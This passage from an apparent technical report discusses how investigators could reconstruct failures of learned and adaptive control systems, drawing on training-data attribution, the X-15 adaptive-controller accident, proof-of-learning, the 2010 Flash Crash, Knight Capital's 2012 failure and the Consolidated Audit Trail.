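θ stands for the trained parameters. ∇ℓᵢ(θ) describes how the error on example i changes with each parameter, and so how training on that example would shift the parameters. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives of the total training error, and describes how sharply that error rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. ∇φ(θ) describes how the output of interest, φ, depends on each parameter. The minus sign appears because training moves the parameters in the direction that reduces error.

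The influence function is most accurate when the removed examples make up a small part of the training data. Suppose a model with one parameter learns the average of its training data. If the data is 0, 0, 0 and 4, the average is 1. Removing the 4 would make it 0, but the influence function predicts 0.25. If the data is 999 zeros and one 4, removing the 4 would again make the average 0, and the influence function predicts 0.000004.

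The exact formula also assumes that training has one best solution and has reached it, and that the result changes smoothly with the weights. Deep networks have many possible solutions, and engineers usually stop training before it settles on any. The Hessian of a network with 10 million parameters has 10¹⁴ entries, far too many to calculate in full, so practical methods approximate it or avoid it.

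Adding up individual influences can hide joint effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, where the model needs group 1 or 2, and also group 3 or 4, to succeed. Removing any single group does no harm, but removing groups 1 and 2 together makes the model fail. The but-for test has the same weakness. Driving data is full of near-duplicates, such as successive frames of the same scene, so such joint effects could easily occur.

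Attribution methods also score only examples in the training set. If an error occurred because nobody collected a certain kind of scene, these methods cannot identify that gap directly.

### How well the estimates match retraining

Researchers check these methods by training models on many different subsets of the data and comparing the results with the methods' predictions. The usual measure, the linear datamodeling score, is the rank correlation between the two, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) reports training a small classifier 40 times on each of 300 subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, for a total of 12,000 training runs.

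| Method | Model | Data removed | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier methods | ResNet-9 (images) | Random 1% | 0.25 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| MAGIC | ResNet-9 (images) | Random 1% | 0.96 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| MAGIC | Gemma-2B (language) | Random 1% | 0.97 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| EK-FAC, averaged over ten models | GPT-2 (language) | Random half | 0.46 | Vary and colleagues |

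EK-FAC estimates the influence of training data using a simplified Hessian, while MAGIC calculates it exactly by working back through every step of training. On Gemma-2B, the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The scores for MAGIC and EK-FAC aren't directly comparable, because their tests removed different amounts of data and treated randomness differently.

Randomness matters because training twice on the same data gives two different networks. On CIFAR-10, Vary and colleagues estimated that the variance from this was typically 3.43 times the variance from changing the data. By their formula, a perfect method would score only

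1 / √(1 + 3.43) ≈ 0.48

against a single retraining for each subset, and about 0.77 against an average of five. They developed a correction that gives a five-run score from two to five times fewer retrainings.

Most methods therefore predict how a training procedure behaves on average, but an accident investigation concerns the one network that was in the car. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, addresses this by fixing the starting parameters, the order of the data and every other random choice, so that only the data can change the result. Its scores on this problem are impressive. But the company must have recorded all those choices, and the training must respond smoothly to small changes in the data. Many standard training programs do not. Engineers can often build a smoother version, but it would produce a different network from the one in the car.

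Methods that need less computation are also improving. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) presents AirRep, which matched the results of actual retraining better than a leading gradient-based method did on four language datasets. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that agreement with retraining does not guarantee that a method will find the relevant documents, and identifies redundant data as one reason for poor performance. None of these tests used a driving network.

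### Retraining without the suspect data

The stronger test is to remove the suspect examples, train the network again and see whether the error disappears. This avoids approximating how the network learns, and it measures the examples' combined effect if investigators remove them together. As a control, investigators should also train a version without the same number of randomly chosen examples, and they should repeat each version with several random seeds. Otherwise they could easily mistake ordinary variation between training runs for the effect of removing the suspect examples.

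The main obstacle to retraining is that each version requires several complete training runs on the company's computers. Investigators can use attribution to narrow down the possible causes and retrain only to test the few that matter. They may also be able to experiment on a smaller network. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that training data has consistent effects on small and large models, though investigators would have to confirm this for the network in question. If a teacher model was trained on the suspect data, removing that data only from the student's training is not enough, because the student can still learn the error from the teacher.

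### A hypothetical example: a person pushing a bicycle at night

This example is hypothetical, with invented numbers. It is not a finding about Uber's classifier, whose training data the NTSB's reports do not describe.

A car's classifier labels a person pushing a bicycle at night as a vehicle. The training set contains two million labelled objects, but only 40 are people pushing bicycles at night. An attribution method flags 3,000 night-time images of motorcycles as increasing the score for "vehicle". Investigators consider four explanations: too little data, wrong labels, a poor objective and a bad release decision.

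They collect 500 new night scenes with someone pushing a bicycle, retrain the classifier in several ways, and run each version with five seeds.

| Change to training | Average labelled correctly | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 36–47% |
| Remove the 3,000 motorcycle images | 46% | 40–51% |
| Remove 3,000 random images (control) | 41% | 37–46% |
| Correct the labels of the 40 examples | 43% | 37–48% |
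| Give the 40 examples 50 times the weight | 52% | 45–58% |
| Add 2,000 new examples | 89% | 86–92% |
| Add 2,000 ordinary pedestrians (control) | 42% | 37–46% |

Missing data best explains the errors, because adding relevant examples fixed most of them and adding the same number of ordinary pedestrians did not. Removing the motorcycles may have helped slightly, but the ranges overlap too much to be sure.

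If **wrong labels** had caused the error, performance would have improved a lot when investigators corrected them. A bad labeling rule would probably also have caused errors in daylight, where the same rule applied to many more examples.

**A poor objective** is harder to separate from missing data. If training counts every mistake equally, 40 examples make up only 0.002% of the total, so errors on them have almost no effect on training. Investigators can test whether this is the problem by giving those examples more weight. If the extra weight had raised the score on new scenes to nearly 90%, that would have shown that the 40 examples contained enough information and that the objective was at fault. Here it helped somewhat, so the objective made a limited contribution. The effect has to be measured on new scenes because a network can memorise 40 examples without learning what they have in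 common.

Investigators have to look for **a bad release decision** in the evaluation and approval records, because it does not show up in any of these runs. Suppose the company tested the classifier on 20,000 pedestrians and it labelled 97% correctly. Twelve of them were pushing bicycles at night, and it labelled only five of those correctly. The seven errors lowered overall accuracy by less than 0.04 percentage points. Twelve is a small sample, but if the classifier were 97% accurate on such pedestrians, the chance of seven or more independent errors would be far below one in a million.

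If the company's managers saw only the 97%, the evaluation report was at fault for not showing them a clear warning. If they saw the five out of twelve and approved the release for night driving anyway, the decision was at fault, whatever had gone wrong in training. If the dataset requirements never included people pushing bicycles, adding 2,000 examples will fix this error, but the same team could just as easily leave out people in wheelchairs.

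## Controllers that keep learning in operation

In the examples so far, the model in the car has changed only with a software release. If a controller keeps learning while it works, the version that made the decision may no longer exist when investigators arrive. Suppose a car uses its last few minutes of driving as training data. By the time the police arrive, it could have updated itself on the impact and the wait afterwards, so investigators who copied its parameters at the scene would have the wrong model. A hash of the parameters logged at the time of the decision would reveal the mismatch, but investigators couldn't use it to recover the old parameters.

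How serious this is depends on what changes. Classical adaptive control uses a rule written by engineers to adjust a few gains, the numbers that set how strongly a controller responds to an error. A recorder can easily store every value, since three gains saved as 4-byte numbers ten times a second take up about 10 megabytes a day.

A model that updates in the car may change millions of its parameters using data that only that car has collected. After a few weeks, every car runs a slightly different model, and nobody has a copy of a given car's model unless someone saved one.

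If a company retrains its fleet's model centrally and sends out updates over the air, each car's model stays fixed between releases. Investigators need to identify the release the car was running and find it in the archive. Establishing how the company produced that release is harder, especially if it trained each release starting from the previous one.

### Recovering a past model

One step of learning has the form

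θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, dₜ, rₜ)

θₜ stands for the parameters after t updates, along with anything else the training program carries forward, such as running averages of earlier changes. dₜ is the data for the next update, rₜ is any random choice, and U is the program that performs the update. To get from a checkpoint at update c to the model at update n, investigators have to apply U n − c times, with the right data and random choices in the right order. If one batch of data is missing, they can't count on recovering any later model exactly. U also has to round and add numbers as the original hardware did (see "Choosing what to log and how long to keep it").

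An invented example shows how much storage this takes. A car updates 10 million parameters once a second for 15 hours a day, or 54,000 times a day. A checkpoint stores each parameter and its two running averages at 4 bytes per value, which takes 120 megabytes. Each update trains on 32 examples of 4 kilobytes each, which a frozen part of the network has computed from the camera images.

| What the car saves | Volume per day | Work to recover a model |
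|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint after every update | 6.5 TB | None |
| A checkpoint every minute, plus the examples | 115 GB | Up to 60 updates |
| A checkpoint every hour, plus the examples | 8.7 GB | Up to 3,600 updates |
| A checkpoint every hour, plus raw images | 1.7 TB | Up to 3,600 updates |

The last row assumes that the car trains on one image from each of ten cameras per update. Hourly checkpoints with a log of compact examples are by far the cheapest option, but they rely on a long recomputation, and small numerical differences can grow along the way. Suppose each update multiplies the existing difference between the replay and the original by a, and adds a new rounding error ε. After n updates the difference is

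eₙ = ε(aⁿ − 1) / (a − 1)

or nε if a = 1. In ordinary gradient descent, a is roughly 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the curvature of the training error. Differences shrink in directions where the error curves upwards like a bowl, provided the steps aren't too large, and grow where it curves downwards.

With ε = 10⁻⁷ and a = 0.99, the difference never exceeds 0.00001. With a = 1.01, it is 0.000008 after 60 updates, but after 3,600 the formula gives 36 billion, which means the replayed model no longer resembles the original. The developer should test how many updates a replay stays accurate for before choosing a checkpoint interval. If replays from one checkpoint don't reproduce the next, the log is not good enough.

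Learning also makes counterfactual tests ambiguous. If investigators replay a crash without a near miss that happened an hour earlier, they can keep the parameters the car had at the time of the crash or recompute them as if the near miss had never happened. The first test covers only the decision, while the second also covers the learning that led to it. A report has to state which test they ran.

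### The X-15 accident of 1967

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the loss of that aircraft as the only fatal aerospace accident involving a crewed vehicle with adaptive flight control.

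Control surfaces have little effect in thin air and a strong effect in dense air, so a gain that suits one can be useless or dangerous in the other. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the MH-96 dealt with this:

1. It compared the rotation the pilot had commanded with the aircraft's actual rotation, and moved the control surfaces in proportion to the difference. The gain set the proportion.
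2. It raised the gain until the system began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability.
3. If the oscillation exceeded a preset size, it lowered the gain.

The gain therefore rose to its maximum at high altitude and had to fall quickly as the aircraft descended. Play in the mechanical linkages could delay the fall. Large commands could also saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation the system was measuring, so that the gain rose when it should have fallen. This made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll on two flights.

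On 15 November 1967, about a minute after Major Michael Adams launched, an experiment's motor began arcing and disturbed the electrical system. The aircraft drifted off its heading, climbed to 266,000 feet and entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. Adams got out of the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down and diving. According to the timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr), the MH-96 began a self-sustaining oscillation seven seconds later, swinging the control surfaces at their maximum rate of 26 degrees a second. The aircraft began to break up after another 17 seconds, and Adams was killed.

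An accident board reported after two months. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, it concluded that Adams had let the aircraft drift because he was distracted, misread his instruments and possibly had vertigo. It also concluded that the electrical disturbance had degraded the controls and added to his workload, and that the MH-96 had then caused the break-up. The board's two major recommendations were to add a heading display to the control room and to screen pilots for susceptibility to vertigo. Neither concerned the adaptive controller, perhaps because the only X-15 that carried one had been destroyed.

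#### The later simulation

Four decades later, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and the MH-96 for *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008). They wrote that no recorded flight data from the crash was available, so they took the order of events from a published history and the radio transcript. They modeled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, starting 80 seconds into the run.

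The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading, departed from its path near the top of the climb and went into a spinning dive, and the gains of its MH-96 controller oscillated. The researchers then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller designed to remain stable when the control surfaces reach their limits. With the same fault, the simulated aircraft completed the flight. They concluded that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller.

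That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The 80% loss is an assumption, and in Barshi and colleagues' timeline the electrical disturbance ended eight seconds before Adams first reported the spin. The simulated aircraft never recovered from its spin, whereas the real one recovered and then broke up. The new controller differed from the MH-96 in several ways, including what it measured, so the comparison has the same weakness as Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash with much newer software. The study does show that one sudden fault could defeat the MH-96 and that a controller based on later theory can handle it. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), a revised version of the study, is more cautious, describing how events "might have led" to the crash.

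Some telemetry had survived, and Barshi and colleagues include a plot of the MH-96's gains during the flight. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) used reconstructed flight data to reach new conclusions about why the controller performed badly. The NASA reviewers put more weight than the board had on the organisation's failure to require tests of the experiment's motor in high-altitude conditions, and on ground controllers repeatedly telling Adams that the flight looked good. They also noted that the MH-96 was known to oscillate near maximum gain, and that Adams could probably have prevented this by switching it off when he took manual control.

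To explain the oscillation, the reviewers used describing function analysis, an early twentieth-century technique for predicting when certain control systems will oscillate. Orr told NASA (2015) that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed this case. Describing function analysis suits a controller with a few changing gains and a known rule for adjusting them, but it does not suit a network that has changed millions of its own parameters.

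### Proving which training steps a company ran

For a centrally trained fleet, investigators may have to decide whether a company's account of its training is true. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way to check without repeating the whole run:

1. The company saves a checkpoint every k steps, and logs the settings, the choice of examples and a hash of the data for every step.
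2. The verifier looks for the pairs of neighbouring checkpoints between which the parameters changed most.
3. For each of those pairs, the verifier starts from the earlier checkpoint and reruns the k steps.
4. The proof passes if each result is within a set distance, δ, of the later checkpoint.

The tolerance allows for hardware noise. Jia and colleagues proved that if each step adds independent noise, uncertainty about the training path grows in proportion to the number of steps, so short reruns keep the uncertainty small. Jia and colleagues also require a proof for the starting model if the company didn't begin from random parameters, so a carmaker that builds each release on the last would need an unbroken chain of proofs.

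Other researchers soon found ways to forge these proofs. The attacks in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) gave smaller replay errors than the baselines and used fewer resources in most of the settings tested. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) discusses forgeries that pass even though they contain a step that honest training could not have produced. A verifier who checks only the largest changes can easily miss such a step.

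*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that if a forgery succeeded, two different training logs, one with certain examples and one without, could lead to the same final model. A company could then hand investigators a log that omits the examples they suspect. The tolerance is another weakness. Badash and colleagues warn that a dishonest company could hide harmful changes among the rounding differences.

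Exact replay would remove the need for a tolerance. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites a record-and-replay method that exactly reproduced seven models, one of them commercial, but notes that such replays are generally exact only on the same hardware and software version. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (*OPEN-1B*, 2026) removed much of this dependence for a language model of 1.61 billion parameters. They fixed the order of every addition, made the order of the data independent of the number of machines, and calculated each random number from the seed and its position in the sequence. Anyone can replay a single step on an ordinary computer and compare the result with the published one, bit for bit. Replaying the whole run on one machine isn't feasible, so they propose that many people check different steps.

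On the 48 GPUs used for the run, this method was 5.2 times slower than ordinary optimised training, or 6.7 times slower when the researchers also computed a hash after every step. They expect to remove most of the slowdown from hashing. A carmaker might accept such slow training for a short final stage but probably not for all of it, and then there would be no proof for the model from which the final stage started. Even a complete proof establishes only which data the company used. Investigators would still need training-data attribution or retraining to find out how that data affected the model.

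### Rules on change in service

The simplest rule is to freeze the model between releases. Every car with the same release then has the same parameters, so one archived copy is enough for all of them. But a frozen controller can't adjust to conditions its designers didn't anticipate.

A regulator could instead approve limits on change in advance. In the US, a 2022 law allows the Food and Drug Administration to approve a "predetermined change control plan" for a medical device. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they could bring. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. An investigator could check whether the device had stayed within the plan, but would still need the exact model that was running, because many models can satisfy the same limits.

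Limits also have to suit the conditions. The MH-96 had a maximum gain, but a gain that was safe in thin air was too high in the denser air at lower altitudes.

The third option is to let the model learn but save a snapshot at every safety event. In the storage example, a 120-megabyte snapshot adds only about 2% to a 6.2-gigabyte clip of raw sensor data. The car should also stop learning until someone has copied the snapshot. But snapshots would miss incidents that don't set off a trigger. Hourly checkpoints and an update log would cover these, but would take up about 780 gigabytes per car if the company keeps them for 90 days.

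The case for adaptation is good, despite the X-15 accident. NASA found that the MH-96 damped the aircraft's movements on re-entry better than the fixed-gain system in the other two X-15s, and its designers didn't need accurate aerodynamic data in advance. NASA later developed a deliberately simple adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket, which adjusts a conventional fixed-gain controller, and tested it on more than 100 simulated rocket trajectories flown by an F/A-18 jet. A car that can compensate for ice or a damaged tyre might avoid a crash, so it would be wrong to forbid adaptation just to make crashes easier to investigate.

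But compensation can also hide problems. X-15 pilots generally didn't notice when electronic components failed in flight, partly because the gain adjusted itself. They also missed having the familiar changes in feel that they had used to judge their speed. In a car, a controller that corrects for failing brakes without the driver noticing might keep the car on the road until it can no longer correct enough. Earlier test results also become less useful as the model changes.

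These arguments support different rules for different parts of the system. Gains can adapt continuously if the car logs them and warns someone when they move unusually far. Perception networks are better frozen between releases, because a record of their changes is much harder to interpret. If a company still wants them to learn on the road, a regulator could require proof that the company can recover past models. An inspector would pick a car and a random moment from the past month, and the company would have to rebuild the model running then and show that its hash matches the logged one.

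## How regulators reconstructed the 2010 Flash Crash and the Knight Capital failure

Investigators mostly need one company's records to reconstruct what a car did. In a financial market, programs from many companies react to one another within fractions of a second, and each company keeps its own logs. US regulators had to combine such logs after the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. When the brokerage firm Knight Capital failed on 1 August 2012, they could find most of the explanation inside that firm.

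The trading programs in both cases mainly followed rules that people had written, so neither case tests methods for explaining learned behaviour. But the Flash Crash shows that a fast interaction between programs can be hard to explain even when someone could read every one of them.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies' shares, fell nearly 1,000 points within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates trading in shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together. Their staff released preliminary findings on 18 May and a final report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The 151-page preliminary report found no evidence of a typing error,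 hacking or terrorism and set out six working hypotheses, as Compliance Week reported.

The staff used trade and order records from the exchanges and interviewed trading firms. The futures data was much easier to work with than the share data. The investigation centred on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and trades on a single electronic platform run by CME Group in Chicago. Shares, however, trade on many exchanges and private venues, whose records were in different formats and often had no common identifiers. In its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the SEC describes merging such records as cumbersome, slow and prone to error.

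The final staff report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) quote in *The Flash Crash*, gives roughly this order of events, in New York time:

1. **2:32 p.m.** After a day of bad news from Europe, a fund manager starts selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall in prices. It uses a program that aims to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time.
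2. **2:32 to 2:41.** Some of the buyers are high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly and hold positions only briefly.
3. **2:41 to 2:44.** The high-frequency traders sell contracts to reduce their holdings. Trading volume rises, and the fund manager's program sells faster in response.
4. **2:45:13 to 2:45:27.** High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but buy only about 200 more than they sell.
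5. **2:45:28.** Offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. CME's automatic safeguard pauses trading for five seconds, and prices then begin to recover.
6. **From about 2:45.** Many firms' programs stop trading individual shares. Some sell orders find no buyers except at placeholder prices as low as a penny. Exchanges later cancel more than 20,000 trades.
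7. **2:51.** The fund manager's program finishes.

The staff report put the large sell program at the centre of this account. The program's rule can be written as

sₜ = 0.09 × vₜ₋₁

where sₜ is the target number of contracts to sell in one minute and vₜ₋₁ is the number that everyone traded in the minute before. The rule assumes that high volume means there are plenty of buyers. If traders pass the same contracts back and forth and volume rises from 60,000 to 120,000 a minute, the program's target rises from 5,400 to 10,800, although nobody new wants to hold them.

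The staff report also compared this sale with an earlier one by the same fund manager. In the earlier sale, the manager combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. The comparison supports the staff's emphasis on pacing, but market conditions differed between the two days.

### The dispute over the cause

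CME Group (2010) disagreed with this emphasis in a statement the day after the report came out. It said that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume, and that the fund manager had accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low. The manager sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

Figures in the staff report support that last point. The program sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, at roughly 2,600 a minute, and the other 40,000 in the next five or six minutes, at about 7,000 a minute. It sold more than twice as fast while prices were recovering as it had while they were falling. Rapid selling alone can't explain the crash, since prices rose once enough buyers had returned.

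The 5% figure is less persuasive. It is the seller's share of total sales, and much of that total came from traders buying and selling the same contracts within seconds. A trader who only sells can push the price down more than a much busier one who buys as much as they sell. CME also had an interest in the answer, because it ran the market and maintained that its systems had worked properly.

Kirilenko and colleagues studied high-frequency traders using CME's records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. The records did not include traders' strategies, so the researchers sorted accounts by how they traded. According to slides presenting *The Flash Crash*, the high-frequency traders behaved the same way on 6 May as on the earlier days: they held small positions, traded a lot, and accepted other people's offers more often than they supplied their own. The researchers concluded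 that these firms did not cause the crash. They attributed it to a large, short-lived imbalance between investors who wanted to sell and those who wanted to buy, which opportunistic traders would absorb only at a much lower price.

The finding about behaviour is strong because it rests on complete trade records for that market. It does not establish the conclusion about cause on its own, because a program can follow its usual rules and still make an unusual situation worse, much as Uber's software followed its design in Tempe. The trade records cannot show how far prices would have fallen if the high-frequency traders had held their contracts for longer.

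In April 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis in London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them, to mislead others about supply or demand. His program placed large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them as the price changed, so that they rarely traded. Prosecutors said that at times on the day of the crash these orders made up at least a fifth of all visible sell orders, and that they contributed to the fall.

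The staff report had not mentioned Sarao, and a study of completed trades could easily miss him, because an order cancelled before it trades leaves no trade record. But evidence that he placed the orders does not show how much they moved the price. He switched the program off at about 2:40, several minutes before the low. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016, and neither offence requires proof that he caused the crash.

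| Claim | Evidence | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The fund manager sold 35,000 contracts by 2:45 | Trade records | Already settled |
| Few offers to buy remained at 2:45:28 | Order records | Already settled |
| Its sell program set off the crash | Inference from timing, size and the earlier sale | A rerun of the market without the program |
| High-frequency traders did not cause the crash | Trade records, plus an inference about their effect | Reruns in which they trade differently |
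| Firms stopped trading shares because price moves exceeded their internal limits | Mostly interviews | Logs from the firms' own systems |
| Sarao's orders helped push prices down | Order records, plus an inference about their effect | Evidence of how other programs reacted to those orders |

The five-second pause is the closest thing to an experiment in the episode. CME says it led to the recovery by giving traders time to enter new orders. The timing fits, but with only one pause, investigators can't tell whether buyers would have returned at that price anyway.

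Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". This fits the evidence better than blaming any single trader, but it leaves open how much each trader contributed.

### Knight Capital

Knight was one of the largest brokers in the US, handling about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces its failure to a few ordinary software decisions, the first of them made nine years earlier:

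1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers that sent orders to the market.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had filled a customer's order. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg.
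4. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight didn't require anyone to check the work, and nobody noticed.
5. On 1 August seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept sending orders after it had bought or sold enough shares.

While processing 212 small customer orders, the old code made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

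While looking for the fault, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. The flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. In its order, the SEC said that this made the problem worse, but did not say how much of the loss it caused.

#### Evidence outside the trade data

Trade records would have shown that Knight was flooding the market with orders, but not why, since a badly designed strategy or an intruder could have produced a similar flood. The new source code would not have explained it either, because that code worked. Investigators needed the deployment history, which showed that the eighth server was not running the new code. Comparing hashes of the software on each server would have revealed the mismatch before the market opened, and a car should log the same kind of hash.

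The same history is needed to interpret the rollback. Removing the new code exposed old code that should have been deleted years before. An investigator who assumed that all eight servers had the new code might instead have taken any increase in orders after its removal as evidence that the new code had been limiting the problem.

Knight's systems also sent staff 97 automated emails about other orders, starting at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. The emails described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to diagnose the fault afterwards. The emails later helped investigators connect the failure to the disused function and gave them evidence that Knight had a chance to prevent the losses.

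Records of Knight's controls show why the error grew so large. Unmatched trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop the servers from sending orders. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen that displayed no limits and lagged when volume was high.

Knight had received a different kind of warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could send bad orders. The SEC criticised this narrow response, much as the NTSB later criticised Uber for failing to manage kinds of error it should have expected.

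The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million, in the agency's first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. The account of how the failure happened is still convincing because each step follows from written code or a documented action. The claim that a second technician's check could have prevented the failure is counterfactual, but it assumes only that the check would have found a missing file.

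### One firm's code and a market of programs

Knight had nearly everything needed to explain its failure, including the code, the settings, the deployment history and the messages. An engineer could test the explanation by sending a flagged order to an isolated server with the old code.

Nobody could do the same for the Flash Crash. About 250 firms traded E-minis between 2 and 3 p.m. that day, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. A faithful rerun would require each firm's programs, settings and holdings, and a way to predict what its human traders would have done. Changing one program would change the prices that all the others received, and therefore their next orders. Investigators could simulate three possible reactions by one pedestrian after the Tempe crash, but in a market they would have to guess the reactions of hundreds of participants,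 each of which depends on the others. Formal definitions of cause (see "Deciding which factors count as causes") don't remove this problem, because applying them requires equations for those reactions.

The same contrast would apply to learned systems. If Knight's servers had used neural networks, the deployment history would still have shown that one of them was running an old model, but not why that model kept buying. If cars from several companies collided after reacting to one another, a complete log from each car would establish the sequence of events, but investigators would need all the companies' software to test what started it.

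### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC's main answer to scattered records was the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database of trading in American shares and options. The SEC adopted the rule requiring it in July 2012, three weeks before Knight's failure, and approved the detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges reported that the system was fully in place in July 2024, 14 years after the Flash Crash.

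The database tracks each order from its origin through any routing, change, cancellation or execution (Federal Register, 2026). Because it includes cancelled orders, investigators can look for spoofing as well as harmful trades. They could also link customers' orders to the orders a broker sends out, and see that 212 customer orders had produced millions of broker orders.

But the database would not have shown regulators Knight's missed server or reused flag. It also leaves out futures, so they would still need CME's records of the E-mini trades at the centre of the Flash Crash.

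#### Clocks

Investigators can put the events in one order's history in sequence by following its identifiers. To establish whether one firm's order came before another's, they usually depend on clocks. Brokers must keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, and those used only for manual orders within one second. Two brokers can both comply and still disagree by 100 milliseconds, during which Knight's servers made about 150 trades on average. The database therefore can't reliably show which of two brokers' programs reacted to the other if they acted within that interval. (Power grids need much closer agreement, as "Applying the method to power grids and other infrastructure" explains.)

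In November 2026 the SEC proposed putting these limits into its own federal rule. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), firms would also have to check their clocks before the market opens and during the day, and keep the logs for at least three years. After an accident, investigators could use those logs to correct for a clock's measured error instead of assuming the largest error the rule allows.

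#### Cost and privacy

In 2016 the SEC expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the initial budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. The plan allowed for 58 billion records a day, and trading has produced far more.

Critics also object that the government could watch individual investors. The original plan called for names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. In 2020 the SEC exempted the exchanges from collecting the most sensitive items, and in 2025 it exempted them from collecting most of the rest for Americans. In January 2026 it made these exemptions permanent and allowed the exchanges to delete personal details they had already collected. Regulators who need a name now have to get it from older sources, such as the "electronic blue sheets" that brokers fill in on request. Identifying a suspect will therefore take longer, but this seems a reasonable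 compromise, since investigators can usually reconstruct the sequence of orders before they know who placed them.

*It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, by SIFMA, which represents securities firms that help pay for the system, raises the privacy risks along with cost overruns and poor governance. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the funding arrangement, mainly because the SEC had not adequately justified letting exchanges pass their share of the cost on to brokers, according to *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The two-year replacement divides the cost of each transaction equally between the exchange and the brokers on the two sides.

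The November 2026 proposal would go much further. It would rescind the 2012 rule and have the SEC own and run the database with money from Congress, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Exchanges and brokers would continue to report largely the same data. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and the SEC has not said when it will decide. Public funding would end the argument between exchanges and brokers over fees, but the record would then depend on continued funding from Congress.

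## Applying the method to power grids and other infrastructure

In a power grid, as in a financial market, equipment from many companies reacts to shared signals within fractions of a second. The grid's signals are voltage and frequency, and a generator that disconnects changes both for its neighbours almost at once. If a learned controller helped to cause an outage, investigators would have to work out the order of its actions and those of all the other equipment, even when several events fell within the same tenth of a second.

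Investigators would first need to know whether the system issued commands or only advised people. In 2016 a learned system recommended cooling settings to operators at Google's data centres. In 2018 Google let the system control the cooling directly, with a local control system checking its commands and operators able to take over. If a system only advises, investigators need to know what the operator saw and when. If it issues commands, they need the commands and the results of any checks. The same would be true of a tool that suggests switching actions in a grid control room or sets the pumps in a waterworks.

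### What grid recorders store

Power grids already have recorders that could provide part of the evidence for a reconstruction. A sequence-of-events recorder logs when each circuit breaker opens or closes. A fault recorder saves voltage and current waveforms for a short time around a trigger. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) measures the waveform's magnitude and phase angle many times a second and timestamps each measurement from a shared clock. Engineers can compare angles from distant places to see whether two parts of a grid are drifting out of step.

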